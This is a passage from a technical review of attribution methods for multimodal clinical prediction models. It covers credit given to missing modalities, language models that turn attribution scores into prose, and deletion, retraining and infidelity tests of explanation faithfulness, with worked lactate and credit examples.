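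This example doesn't apply to every method. If the model barely uses the X-ray, integrated gradients gives its pixels scores near zero. Displaying both sets of scores in logit units would then show that the model relies on the word. The heat map looks convincing only if the software rescales it to its own maximum, or if it shows attention weights, which always sum to one. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed 55 publications from 2020 to early 2024 and found that attention-based explanations were the most common and often missed interactions between modalities.

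Agarwal's argument is stronger when the table and text interact. If we explain the lactate model's table while holding the note fixed, then explain the note while holding the table fixed, we get the leave-one-out scores, which count the interaction twice. But if a model only adds a table score to a text score, separate explanations lose nothing as long as they use the same scale and compatible baselines.

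Explaining both modalities together doesn't fully solve the problem. For the patient with both signs, an additive model with the logit −3 + 2a + 1.5w has the same logit (0.5) and the same Shapley values (2 and 1.5) as the original model. But for a patient with raised lactate alone, the additive model's logit is −1, while the original's is −2. Any method that returns one number per feature can miss this difference.

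Agarwal proposes testing explanations by masking a whole modality. If the model's output changes, the explanation for that modality must change by at least a set proportion. Agarwal intends this condition to catch an explanation that credits an X-ray the model ignored, but it can't, because it sets only a minimum. Like leave-one-out, it treats modalities that duplicate each other as unused. The paper illustrates its argument with individual examples but doesn't measure how often separate explanations mislead people.

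### Scoring pairs of features

Two recent methods score the interactions that Agarwal wants explanations to include. *MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) applies the interaction formula to every pair of an image patch and a word. For each pair, it calculates the interaction with different random sets of other features present and averages the results. A positive score means the patch and the word contribute more together than separately. A negative score can mean either that they duplicate each other or that they conflict.

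The number of model calls grows with the number of pairs. A record with 13 measurements and a 200-word note has 2,600 pairs, which would take roughly 330,000 calls with the 128 random sets that Wang and Wang used. To summarise a prediction, they divided the sum of the positive scores by the sum of all absolute scores. This ratio averaged 0.515 on general questions about images and 0.517 on diagnosing rare diseases from photographs. Random errors around zero would give about 0.5, so these averages are weak evidence of real interactions. Wang and Wang supported the method mainly with case studies and did not test it on a model with known interactions.

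Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, build the distinction into their model, FL-I2MoE, which contains several smaller networks called experts. Training encourages some experts to use information found in only one modality, one to use information that both modalities share, and one to use combinations of the modalities. The model's prediction is a weighted average of the experts' predictions.

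Kim and colleagues score interactions much as MultiSHAP does, and add a separate score for redundancy, meaning that either feature could replace the other. It is high when the better feature alone has a large positive effect and adding the other changes little. The formula gives these results for lactate and one word:

| Model | Lactate alone | Word alone | Both | Interaction | Redundancy score |
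|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original lactate model | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.29 |
| Either source is enough | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | −3.5 | 3.5 |
| Word has no effect | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |

The last row shows a flaw in the redundancy score. An irrelevant word scores as high as a true duplicate because the formula doesn't measure whether the weaker feature would be enough alone. Kim and colleagues reduce this risk by considering only features that rank highly. The interaction score does distinguish the two cases.

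To test the scores, they masked either the pairs of features with the highest interaction scores or random pairs of important features. When predicting film genres from posters and plots, masking the top pairs reduced the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.679 to 0.560, while masking random pairs reduced it to 0.570. On tweets with images, accuracy was 0.680 either way, so the interaction ranking was no better than chance there. None of their datasets contains a table. The experts are also part of the network, so a hospital would have to replace its existing model to use them.

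## Explanations when part of the record is missing

Hospital records often lack a whole modality. In *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, 2025), 35% of the 20,000 patients drawn from MIMIC-IV had no eligible discharge summary. Most models still need an input for the missing modality, so developers supply a placeholder. This placeholder is part of the input behind the actual prediction, unlike the masks that explanation software inserts temporarily.

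Suppose a patient in the lactate example has raised lactate but no note. One note in five contains the word "unresponsive", so the developers set w to the average, 0.2. The logit becomes −3 + 1 + 0.1 + 0.4 = −1.5. The Shapley values, relative to a patient with neither sign, are 1.2 for lactate and 0.3 for the missing note. Leaving the text blank doesn't avoid the problem, because a text encoder also returns an embedding for an empty string.

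Shapley values are guaranteed to give zero credit to a feature that the input marks as missing, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) explains. This guarantee does not cover filled-in values, because they are not marked as missing. The choice of filler can also distort the scores. *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of filling gaps and found that the one with the best predictions did not necessarily give the most accurate Shapley values. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) reports that filling gaps produced mean squared errors up to 3.1 times those of methods that avoid it.

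### Phantom attribution in dementia prognosis

Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, calls credit for an unobserved modality phantom attribution and measures it as a share:

phantom attribution mass = Σ |credit of absent modalities| / Σ |credit of all modalities|

In the lactate example, the missing note's share of the credit is 0.3/1.5, or 20%. If faithfulness means matching what the model computed, the 0.3 is correct, because the value assumed for the missing note did raise the logit. But it is wrong to label the increase as an effect of the note itself. Kamalov, by contrast, considers any such credit unfaithful, since an absent modality carries no information about the patient.

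The study predicted which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. It included 307 participants with complete data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a research cohort; 91 of them developed dementia. The six modalities were brain MRI, amyloid PET (a scan for a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease), spinal fluid tests, a genotype, cognitive tests and demographics. The inputs were measurements and features computed from images, not clinical notes, so the percentages may not apply when text is missing.

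Kamalov treated cognitive tests and demographics as always available and masked the other four modalities in all 15 possible combinations. Restoring the hidden values showed how much each would have changed the prediction. Because there were only six modalities, the software could compute their exact Shapley values. It did this for five ways of handling missing modalities, using two reference inputs.

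| Strategy | What the model receives for an absent modality | AUROC | Phantom share, average reference | Phantom share, sampled reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean imputation | The training average of each feature | 0.881 | 0% | 17.8% |
| Multiple imputation | Twenty estimates based on the observed modalities | 0.892 | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| Indicator | The training averages and a flag for absence | 0.897 | 11.8% | 11.7% |
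| Placeholder | A vector learned in training | 0.893 | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Dropout | Nothing | 0.895 | 19.0% | 13.1% |

With the sampled reference, absent modalities got 12% to 23% of the credit. Their share was 5% to 10% when one modality was absent and 28% to 45% when four were. If all six modalities got equal credit, the share would be 36% on average and 67% with four absent. Amyloid PET got the most credit while absent, up to 21% when it was the only modality missing.

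The placeholder and dropout strategies left phantom credit, although Kamalov had expected little or none. The reference input contains all six modalities, so even removing one completely counts as a change from the reference. The problem did not show up in accuracy, because the differences in AUROC between strategies were within their margins of error.

### Why mean imputation scored both zero and 18%

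The zero for mean imputation is an artefact, because a feature equal to its baseline always scores zero. The average reference sets every feature to its training average, and mean imputation replaces a missing scan with that same average. In the lactate example, changing the baseline for the note from 0 to 0.2 would also cut its credit from 0.3 to zero, with the same model and the same patient. The experiments in *Which Modality Decides?* contain a similar case, where a fully corrupted image or text is identical in every coalition and so always gets zero credit.

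The sampled reference takes values from real participants and averages the resulting predictions. That average usually differs from the prediction for a participant with average values. Suppose half of all scans show low amyloid and half show high amyloid, and the model predicts a risk of 0.1 below a threshold and 0.5 above it, so the average prediction is 0.3. Mean imputation replaces a missing scan's amyloid value with the average. If that average lies just below the threshold, the model predicts 0.1, and the missing scan gets a credit of 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2.

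The paper's methods section is inconsistent on this point. According to one sentence, each coalition replaces modalities with the strategy's own filler. That would compare the filler with itself and give zero phantom credit for all five strategies, so the published percentages must come from the two references. Kamalov recommends the sampled reference as the default and advises authors always to state which reference they used.

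### Language models that narrate the scores

Patients and loan applicants can rarely interpret a table of Shapley values, so developers increasingly ask a language model to turn one into prose. This step can introduce new errors. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain adverse decisions about credit, promotion and education from the three highest-ranked features. The share of features whose direction of effect was stated correctly ranged from 71% for GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, to 99% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

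Most of the errors sounded reasonable. In the credit data, having no checking account, or no or unknown savings, counted in an applicant's favour. GPT-4o mini always presented these as drawbacks, while the two best models described them correctly 80% to 94% of the time. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) reports a credit explanation that reversed three of its four factors, but that is a single case from a model with only 2.7 billion parameters.

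Kamalov tested narration with missing data on a much larger scale. Four language models wrote 51,200 reports, covering 40 patients under every combination of missing modalities, all five strategies and four kinds of prompt. Three were open-weight Qwen2.5 models from 2024, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the fourth was Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026. The simplest prompt contained the attribution table, including its phantom credit, and a list of the observed modalities. The second also named the absent ones. The third required a template with a field for missing data, and the fourth added up to three rounds of automatic correction.

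| Prompt | Qwen: absences acknowledged | Sonnet: absences acknowledged | Qwen: right about missing tests | Sonnet: right about missing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 47.9% | 90.0% | 38.7% | 16.8% |
| Absences named | 88.1% | 88.2% | 26.8% | 6.3% |
| Template | 84.8% | 94.5% | 40.5% | 81.5% |
| Template and correction | 83.6% | 95.2% | 69.4% | 99.9% |

Telling the Qwen models which modalities were missing raised the share of absences they acknowledged from 48% to 88%. It also reduced the share of claims citing an absent modality as evidence, from 2.1% to 0.1%. Sonnet acknowledged 90% of absences without being told. Results were similar for 60 patients whose data really were incomplete.

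The instruction to name what is missing also led small models to report a modality as unavailable when it had been observed. The Qwen models did this in 3% of their reports on patients with complete data. It never happened with the template, where the model could write "none" in the field.

Phantom attribution in the table also made errors in the prose more likely. Kamalov reports that the odds of a claim citing an absent modality as evidence doubled as phantom attribution mass rose from 0% to 100%. An increase of ten percentage points would raise the odds by about 7%, so the wording of the prompt mattered far more for these models.

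### Which test to order next

A clinician with an incomplete record may want to know whether another test would change the prediction. Kamalov counted a change if restoring the hidden values moved the predicted probability by at least 0.10. Restoring amyloid PET changed the prediction in 26% to 43% of cases, depending on the strategy, and restoring the genotype changed it in only 3% to 10%.

The language models were poor at predicting whether a missing test would change the assessment, which is unsurprising because the attribution table doesn't contain the answer. The Qwen models said it would in 71% of their statements, but it did in only 26% of cases. Sonnet said in 76% of its statements that it would not, and the assessment changed in 17% of cases. Always answering "no change" would have been right about 74% of the time on the Qwen models' cases and 83% on Sonnet's. The Qwen models' 69%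 after correction and Sonnet's 82% with the template are both below these baselines.

Sonnet's scores with the first two prompts may be too low. The accuracy figures cover 5,223 of its statements, while the breakdown by modality covers 4,837. The totals agree only if nearly all of the other 386 were counted as errors, and some of those may have been vague rather than wrong.

A clinic couldn't reach Sonnet's 99.9% after correction in the same way. The correction step restored the hidden test result, compared the new prediction with Sonnet's statement and returned any error. If a patient never had a scan, there is no result to restore. A hospital could instead run the prediction model on several plausible scan results and report the range of risks. Kamalov suggests either generating statements about missing tests from hypothetical values or leaving them out.

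Models that explain their own predictions also misjudge how missing evidence would affect their answers. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) asked ten vision-language models, which read images and text, whether restoring a missing input would change their answer, and then restored it. In 78 of 80 settings, the answers changed more often than the models had predicted. When classifying films from a poster or a plot summary alone, the typical model predicted that the other input would change its answer on about 10% of films at most, but its answer changed on 70%.

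### How far language models did the scoring

In Kamalov's study, a language model split the reports into claims, and fixed rules checked each claim against the attribution table or the restored prediction. The rules were poor at catching claims that got the direction of a feature's effect wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 annotated 50 reports and found that 27 contained such an error or misstated a fact about the patient. The rules had caught none of them. A physician confirmed all 50 annotations.

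Kamalov therefore had two Claude models judge a sample of 1,626 reports. By their count, the Qwen models got the direction right in 86% to 88% of claims whatever the prompt, and Sonnet in at least 99.9%. Automatic correction did not help, although corrected claims had received almost perfect rule-based scores.

The original plan was for two human annotators to analyse 200 reports and two physicians to rate 50, but neither happened. Claude models also judged a Claude model, and language models tend to favour text from their own family, so Sonnet's near-perfect direction score deserves some caution. Van den Bulck and colleagues avoided this problem by using a checking model from a company whose models had written none of their narratives. The scores for missing tests have a firmer basis because they use the restored predictions, though a language model still had to identify what each report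 claimed.

### When absence is itself information

Doctors order tests because of what they already suspect, so the absence of a test can be evidence about the patient. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. Whether a doctor had ordered a test was associated with three-year survival for 233 of 272 tests, regardless of the result. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of orders predicted survival better than the results did.

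The absence of notes or images can also help predict outcomes. Liang and colleagues found that 20.7% of patients with data in all four modalities studied returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 13.3% of the others. Adding the pattern of missing modalities to their model raised the AUROC for readmission from 0.706 to 0.735, but the same step changed how the network combined modalities, so the pattern may not explain the whole gain. *Benchmarking missing-values approaches for predictive models on health databases* (2022) gives more direct evidence, since adding flags for missing values to models that used imputation significantly improved their predictions.

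A model may detect missing values even without a flag that marks them. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* notes that the pattern of measurements stays partly accessible after imputation. With mean imputation, for example, a network could learn to recognise the exact average that recurs in thousands of records.

If a model lowers its estimate of a patient's risk because nobody ordered a scan, an attribution that credits the missing scan is faithful. A suitable explanation would be "no scan was ordered", with no mention of amyloid. Kamalov acknowledges that phantom attribution mass combines this kind of credit with credit for invented values, and that the two can't be separated using the data.

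### Separating the filler from the fact of absence

For a model with an absence flag, the software can score the flag and the filler as two players. Take an invented model with the logit

z = −2 + 2m − 0.5r

where m is 1 for a positive amyloid scan and 0 for a negative one, and r is 1 if there was no scan. For an unscanned patient, the developers set m to the average, 0.4. Compared with a patient who had a negative scan, the filler gets +0.8 and the flag −0.5. As a single player, the scan would get +0.3. If the developers used a filler of 0.1 instead, the filler would get +0.2 and the scan as a whole −0.3. The credit for the missing scan would change sign even though nothing about the patient had changed, while the flag would still get −0.5.

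A simpler check is to change only the filler value and run the model again. If the prediction never changes, the model ignores the filler, and any attribution to that feature must come from the value being missing. *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values* (McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues, 2024) introduces a model that separates the two effects by giving missingness its own terms.

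Neither check shows whether the model learned from doctors' decisions about whom to test. To find out, developers could take records from patients with complete data, delete modalities at random, and train a second model on the result. Absence would then carry no information about the patient, so any credit still assigned to a missing modality must have another source.

Kamalov's placeholder and dropout models come close to this experiment. They were trained on patients with complete data, with absences introduced at random, yet absent modalities still received about 13% of the credit under the sampled reference. Informative absence is therefore unlikely to explain that 13%. More likely, these models rely more on the remaining evidence when a scan is missing. A poor memory score may count for more without a scan to offset it, and the Shapley calculation assigns part of that shift to the missing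 scan.

Even when a missing value is informative, that information can become outdated. If a hospital starts scanning everyone with memory problems, a missing scan may come to reflect a broken scanner rather than a doctor's lack of concern. The old model would still lower its risk estimate for patients without a scan, and an explanation that attributed the lower estimate to the missing scan would still be faithful to the model. The pattern of missing data can also change how useful each modality appears. *ICYM2I* (Choi, Jeanselme et al., 2025) simulated two equally useful modalities, then made the second missing more often when the first had a high value. Among the complete records, the AUROC for the first modality alone fell from 0.83 to 0.66, while the AUROC for the second alone rose from 0.84 to 0.93.

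## Tests of whether an attribution follows the model

Nobody can look up the correct attribution for a trained network, so researchers test attributions indirectly. They change features with high scores and check whether the prediction responds as the scores imply. Most of these tests were developed for text or images, and they are harder to apply to records that combine a table with a note.

### Deletion and insertion curves

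A deletion test ranks the features by attribution, removes them one at a time from the top, and records the prediction after each removal. If the ranking is faithful, the prediction should fall early. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) summarises the result as the average fall:

AOPC = (1/N) Σ_i [ f(x) − f(x without its top i features) ]

N is the number of features and f is usually the probability of the predicted class. The lactate patient's probability of death is 0.622. Removing lactate lowers it to 0.076, and then removing the word lowers it to 0.047. These drops of 0.546 and 0.575 from the original average to an AOPC of 0.56. Removing the word first gives an AOPC of 0.54.

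An insertion test starts from the empty record and restores features in order from the top of the ranking, so a faithful ranking should raise the prediction early. Restoring lactate first raises the probability from 0.047 to 0.119, while restoring the word first raises it only to 0.076. Putting lactate first does better on both tests, but by small margins, because most of this patient's risk comes from having both signs.

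### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, score a selected set of features in two ways:

comprehensiveness = p(full record) − p(record without the selected features)

sufficiency = p(full record) − p(selected features alone)

Here p is the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. High comprehensiveness is good, and so is low sufficiency.

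| Selected feature | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0.622 − 0.076 = 0.546 | 0.622 − 0.119 = 0.503 |
| "Unresponsive" | 0.622 − 0.119 = 0.503 | 0.622 − 0.076 = 0.546 |

Lactate scores better on both measures, though neither feature is close to sufficient alone. The measures can also conflict. In the earlier model that needs only one report of the raised lactate, the lactate column has a perfect sufficiency score of 0, but its comprehensiveness score is also 0, the same as for an irrelevant word.

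DeYoung and colleagues scored a whole ranking by averaging each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, and scored random rankings for comparison. In these 2019 experiments, LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. On a fact-checking dataset it scored 0.212, while attention weights scored 0.037, barely above the 0.034 for random rankings. But on five of the seven datasets, attention weights matched the words people had marked as evidence better than LIME did, so the more plausible explanation was often the less faithful one by this test.

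### Correlation between scores and measured effects

A correlation test uses the relative sizes of the scores, whereas deletion tests use only their order. The software draws many random sets of features, adds up the attributions in each set, and measures how far the model's output falls when those features are replaced with baseline values. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, define fidelity as the correlation between these sums and the measured falls. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the correlation unchanged, so the test can't show whether the scores have the right scale.

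Infidelity does test the scale. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe it as the average squared difference between the change that the scores predict and the change in the model's output. In the lactate example, deleting lactate lowers the logit by 3, deleting the word lowers it by 2.5, and deleting both lowers it by 3.5. The infidelity of the earlier scores depends on which of these deletions the test includes:

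| Method | Scores: lactate, word | Single deletions only | All three deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 3, 2.5 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Shapley values | 2, 1.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| LIME, with the earlier weights | 2.33, 1.83 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Lower is better, so leave-one-out does better if the test uses only single deletions, and LIME does better if it uses all three deletions. No pair of scores could reach zero on all three, because the single deletions require scores of 3 and 2.5, while deleting both inputs requires scores that add up to 3.5. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) describe the same conflict in *Normalized AOPC* for a model that outputs 1 if either of two inputs is present. Single deletions require both scores to be 0, but deleting both inputs requires them to add up to 1.

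A low correlation between attribution scores and measured effects can result from interactions or duplicated information, as well as from a poor attribution method. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested sets of models that fit the same data about equally well. The rank correlation between SHAP scores and measured effects averaged about 0.62 for house prices, but only about 0.3 for wine quality, where the inputs are 11 correlated chemical measurements.

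### Methods that share an operation with the test

Leave-one-out has an unfair advantage in deletion tests. If the test removes one feature, that feature's comprehensiveness is its leave-one-out score, measured as a probability. The 0.546 and 0.503 in the lactate example come from the same two deletions as the leave-one-out scores of 3 and 2.5. No method can choose a better single feature to delete, so leave-one-out's top result in this test is not independent evidence that it is faithful.

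Leave-one-out can lose its advantage when the test removes several features. Suppose the table and the note both report a raised lactate, either report is enough to add 3.5 to the logit, and a fast heart rate adds 0.5. The model predicts a 0.731 probability of death. Leave-one-out gives each lactate report a score of zero, because the other report remains, and ranks heart rate first. Deleting its top two features removes heart rate and one lactate report, which lowers the probability only to 0.622. Shapley values rank the two lactate reports first, and deleting both lowers the probability to 0.076.

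LIME also has something in common with these tests, since it fits its scores to the model's outputs on texts with deleted words. A test can also favour methods that use the same stand-in for removed words. Edin and colleagues used the mask token both to compute integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP scores and to test them, which probably favoured these methods over attention weights.

*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) searches directly for the ranking with the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency, instead of using an attribution method. Even its simplest search beat LIME and ran more than ten times faster. The paper concludes that anyone who accepts these measures as the standard of quality might as well use the search. That is reasonable for finding the words whose deletion matters most, but the scores no longer provide a separate check on the explanation,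 because the search has optimised them.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) gave each method about 1,000 passes through the model. Random search, which draws random sets of words and keeps the best one, beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

### Comparing AOPC between models

A perfect attribution can score higher on one model than on another. Edin and colleagues give two linear models with four inputs, all equal to 1:

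f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Both f₁ and f₂ output 1, and each input's true contribution is its coefficient. The correct ranking has an AOPC of 0.75 on f₁ but 0.90 on f₂, because f₂ relies mostly on one input. Interactions between inputs also affect AOPC. In the original lactate model, even the worse ranking scores 0.54, while in the model that needs only one report of the raised lactate, both rankings score 0.29.

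The limits vary as much in real networks. For one set of short reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 on one language model and 0.8 on another. A score of 0.25 would be close to perfect on the first and poor on the second. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale the score:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of the features. An approximate search needs about B × N² model calls, where N is the number of features and B is the number of candidate orders kept at each step. With B = 5, the 213-feature record used earlier needs about 227,000 calls, compared with 213 for the ordinary AOPC. B = 5 was enough for most of the datasets tested, but one collection of news articles needed B = 1,000.

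Normalising AOPC matters mainly when comparing models. Across five datasets, the Kendall correlation between rankings before and after normalisation was 0.81 to 0.99 for attribution methods, but 0.25 to 1.00 for models. Unnormalised AOPC is therefore usually adequate for comparing SHAP with integrated gradients on one network. It can't show that a serialised model has more faithful explanations than a late-fusion model, and Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that used it to compare models.

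### One deletion budget for columns and words

Deletion tests often remove a fixed percentage of features, which treats a table column and a word as equal units. In the record with 13 measurements and a 200-word note, the top 5% is about 11 features. Removing them deletes 85% of the table if they are all measurements, but less than 6% of the note if they are all words.

Suppose the table and the note each add 2 to the logit, spread evenly over their features. Deleting 11 measurements lowers the logit by 1.7, while deleting 11 words lowers it by 0.1. An explanation is therefore correct to rank the measurements first, but the test then stops deleting features before it reaches the note, so an explanation with random word scores would score just as well. A reader could also mistake the larger fall for evidence that the model relies more on the table.

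Separate budgets avoid this problem. The software can delete the top 10% of columns and leave the note intact, then delete the top 10% of words and leave the table intact, and report both results. The unit still matters, because deleting a given number of sentences would remove more of the note than deleting the same number of words.

### Removal followed by retraining

The tests so far give the model altered records that may be unlike anything in its training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with a constant value, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images still contained most of the useful information, but the original network couldn't use it.

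The ROAR (remove and retrain) test deletes the top-ranked features from every training and test example, trains a new network on the result, and measures its accuracy. A good ranking should make accuracy fall sharply. In experiments on images, training was repeated five times for each method and removal level, and plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than random rankings of the pixels.

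However, ROAR tests a retrained model, not the one being explained. Suppose a mortality model uses the lactate column and ignores the note, which always repeats the lactate result. An attribution that gives all the credit to the column is correct. But if ROAR deletes the column, the retrained model can learn to read the lactate from the note, so accuracy stays the same and the attribution looks wrong. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem of duplicated information. They recommend testing several removal levels, since accuracy should drop once all the copies are gone. ROAR also scores a method over a whole dataset, so it can't check the explanation for one patient.

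Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR also gives better results to blurry attribution maps. Blurring a map can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. The reason appears to be the shape of the deleted area. On photographs of birds, accuracy was 71% after half of the pixels were deleted at random, but 28% after one random rectangle of the same size was deleted. Gradients often produce scattered maps, so this may partly explain their poor results. Tests on text could have a similar bias, since deleting a whole passage removes facts that scattered deletions might leave recoverable.

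### Training with masked copies

Hase and colleagues use the same model for prediction and testing, but prepare it for masked inputs. During training, they add a masked copy of each text that keeps the original label and between 5% and 50% of the words.

Suppose a network learns to classify single words as positive or negative. Deleting the word leaves only a mask token, which the network was never given in this training. Its output for the mask therefore depends largely on chance factors such as its random starting weights, and so does any comprehensiveness score calculated from that output. The score correctly measures the change in output, but people expect it to reflect what the network learned from data.

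This remedy doubles the size of each training batch. It lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets but improved accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points. The best comprehensiveness that random search could find fell by as much as 24 points. According to Hase and colleagues, such falls occur because ordinary models have not been trained on masked inputs, which makes it easier to find deletions that push the models' confidence to an extreme. Some of the change could also come from different AOPC limits, since the two kinds of training produce different models.

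*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of a stated set of changes to within a stated tolerance and the model's training covered the altered inputs. This is stricter than requiring an explanation to match what the model computed, because a model can respond consistently to inputs it has never learned to interpret. For a record that combines table cells and text, training would have to cover missing cells and missing words in the combinations that the test uses.

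### Planted features

Researchers can also plant features whose role is known and check whether the attribution method finds them, as Bastings and colleagues did with inserted tokens. This test doesn't need a deletion curve, so it avoids several of the biases above.

Data whose informative features are known can also reveal faults in other tests. Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information, and ranked the 12 useless ones first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With ROAR, which retrains the model after removing features, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone.

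Tests on synthetic data can check how much credit each feature receives as well as how the features rank. *NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) used data with known feature effects. The paper's own method scored 0.989 for reproducing these effects, compared with 0.966 for KernelSHAP and 0.922 for integrated gradients. But if a network learns the effects imperfectly, an explanation faithful to the network will score lower.

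Researchers could plant an unusual value in a record's column and a code word in its note. The label could depend on the value alone, the word alone, either one, or only the two together. These versions would test whether a method can distinguish a note the model ignores from one that duplicates the column or interacts with it. But a method that succeeds with a code word might still fail with real notes, where the evidence may be spread over many ordinary words.

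### Size and sign

An attribution can identify the most important features and still get their directions wrong. A deletion test that ranks features by absolute score gives the same result if every sign is reversed, but a clinician reading the reversed scores would mistake a reassuring finding for a danger. A separate check is to delete each feature and compare the direction of the change in the model's output with the sign of the feature's score.

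Interactions complicate this check too. If the logit is z = a + w − 3aw, adding a to an empty record raises it by 1, but adding a when w is present lowers it by 2. The Shapley value for a is −0.5, which matches the sign of only the second change.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested the size and sign of SHAP's attributions separately, using features inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model. A second network had split the model's internal activity into thousands of features, and a small classifier used them to predict whether a film review was positive. SHAP scored each feature's contribution to the classifier's prediction. The researchers then strengthened 116 features one at a time and measured how this changed the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

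The rank correlation between the size of the SHAP scores and the size of these effects was 0.256 for a linear probe and 0.279 for a small neural network. The correlations for direction were −0.054 and −0.157, neither statistically significant. On the neural-network probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and a variant of gradient times input agreed with one another much better, at 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that any of them is faithful.

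These results are weaker evidence against SHAP than they seem, because the scores were computed for the probe but the test changed the language model, which may use the features differently. The SHAP values for the linear probe were exact, so the low correlations there can't be due to errors in explaining the probe.

Another problem with the measure of direction is that Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the signed scores over 2,000 sentences. For a linear probe, this average is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its mean in those sentences and its mean in a background sample. Both samples came from random splits of the same data, so the difference should be near zero and its sign largely due to chance. The probe's weights alone correlated with direction at 0.41. For single sentences, with only active features included, the SHAP correlations for direction averaged 0.14 and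 0.09, which is better than with the averaged scores but still weak.

They also edited sentences so they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP picked out the affected features with an AUROC of 0.792. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.520, close to chance.

### Which claim each test supports

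Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this is to be expected, because a list of scores can be read as different claims about the model. It could mean that the prediction depends on the top features, that those features are enough to support it, or that each score predicts the effect of a change. They prove that any one of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank two explanations in the opposite order from the other two.

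| Test | What a good result supports |
|---|---|
| Deletion curve or comprehensiveness | The prediction depends on the top-ranked features as a group |
| Insertion curve or sufficiency | The top-ranked features are enough to support the prediction |
| Correlation with measured effects | Larger scores go with larger effects, for the changes tested |
| Infidelity | The scores predict the size and direction of those effects |
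| ROAR | A new model can't recover the lost information from the other features |
| Planted features | The method finds signals like the planted ones |
| Sign check | The scores give the right direction for the changes tested |

The right test depends on how people will use the explanation. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, though neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving each feature 2, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries.

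If the credit use figure is wrong, correcting it would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors, yet nothing in the notice would lead the applicant to check it. Ranking factors by leave-one-out would put credit use first, but would miss a penalty that either of two factors could trigger on its own.

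## Test results on models of clinical notes and measurements

Most published intensive-care models that combine several kinds of data have no explanations to test. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for Precision Critical Care* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 86 studies, 46 of which combined structured data with text. Only 32 of the 86 used an explanation method, most often attention weights (10 studies) or SHAP (9).

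### Masked words and zeroed measurements

In 2024, Ravichandran and colleagues ran deletion tests on models that predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of a MIMIC-III record. They scored the measurements with integrated gradients and the text with two methods that refine attention weights. They then replaced the top-ranked tokens with a mask token, or the top-ranked time points with zeros, and compared the resulting AUROC with the AUROC after replacing randomly chosen tokens or time points.

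| Number replaced | Top-ranked tokens | Random tokens | Top-ranked time points | Random time points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.769 | 0.801 | 0.664 | 0.726 |
| 10 | 0.744 | 0.800 | 0.595 | 0.674 |
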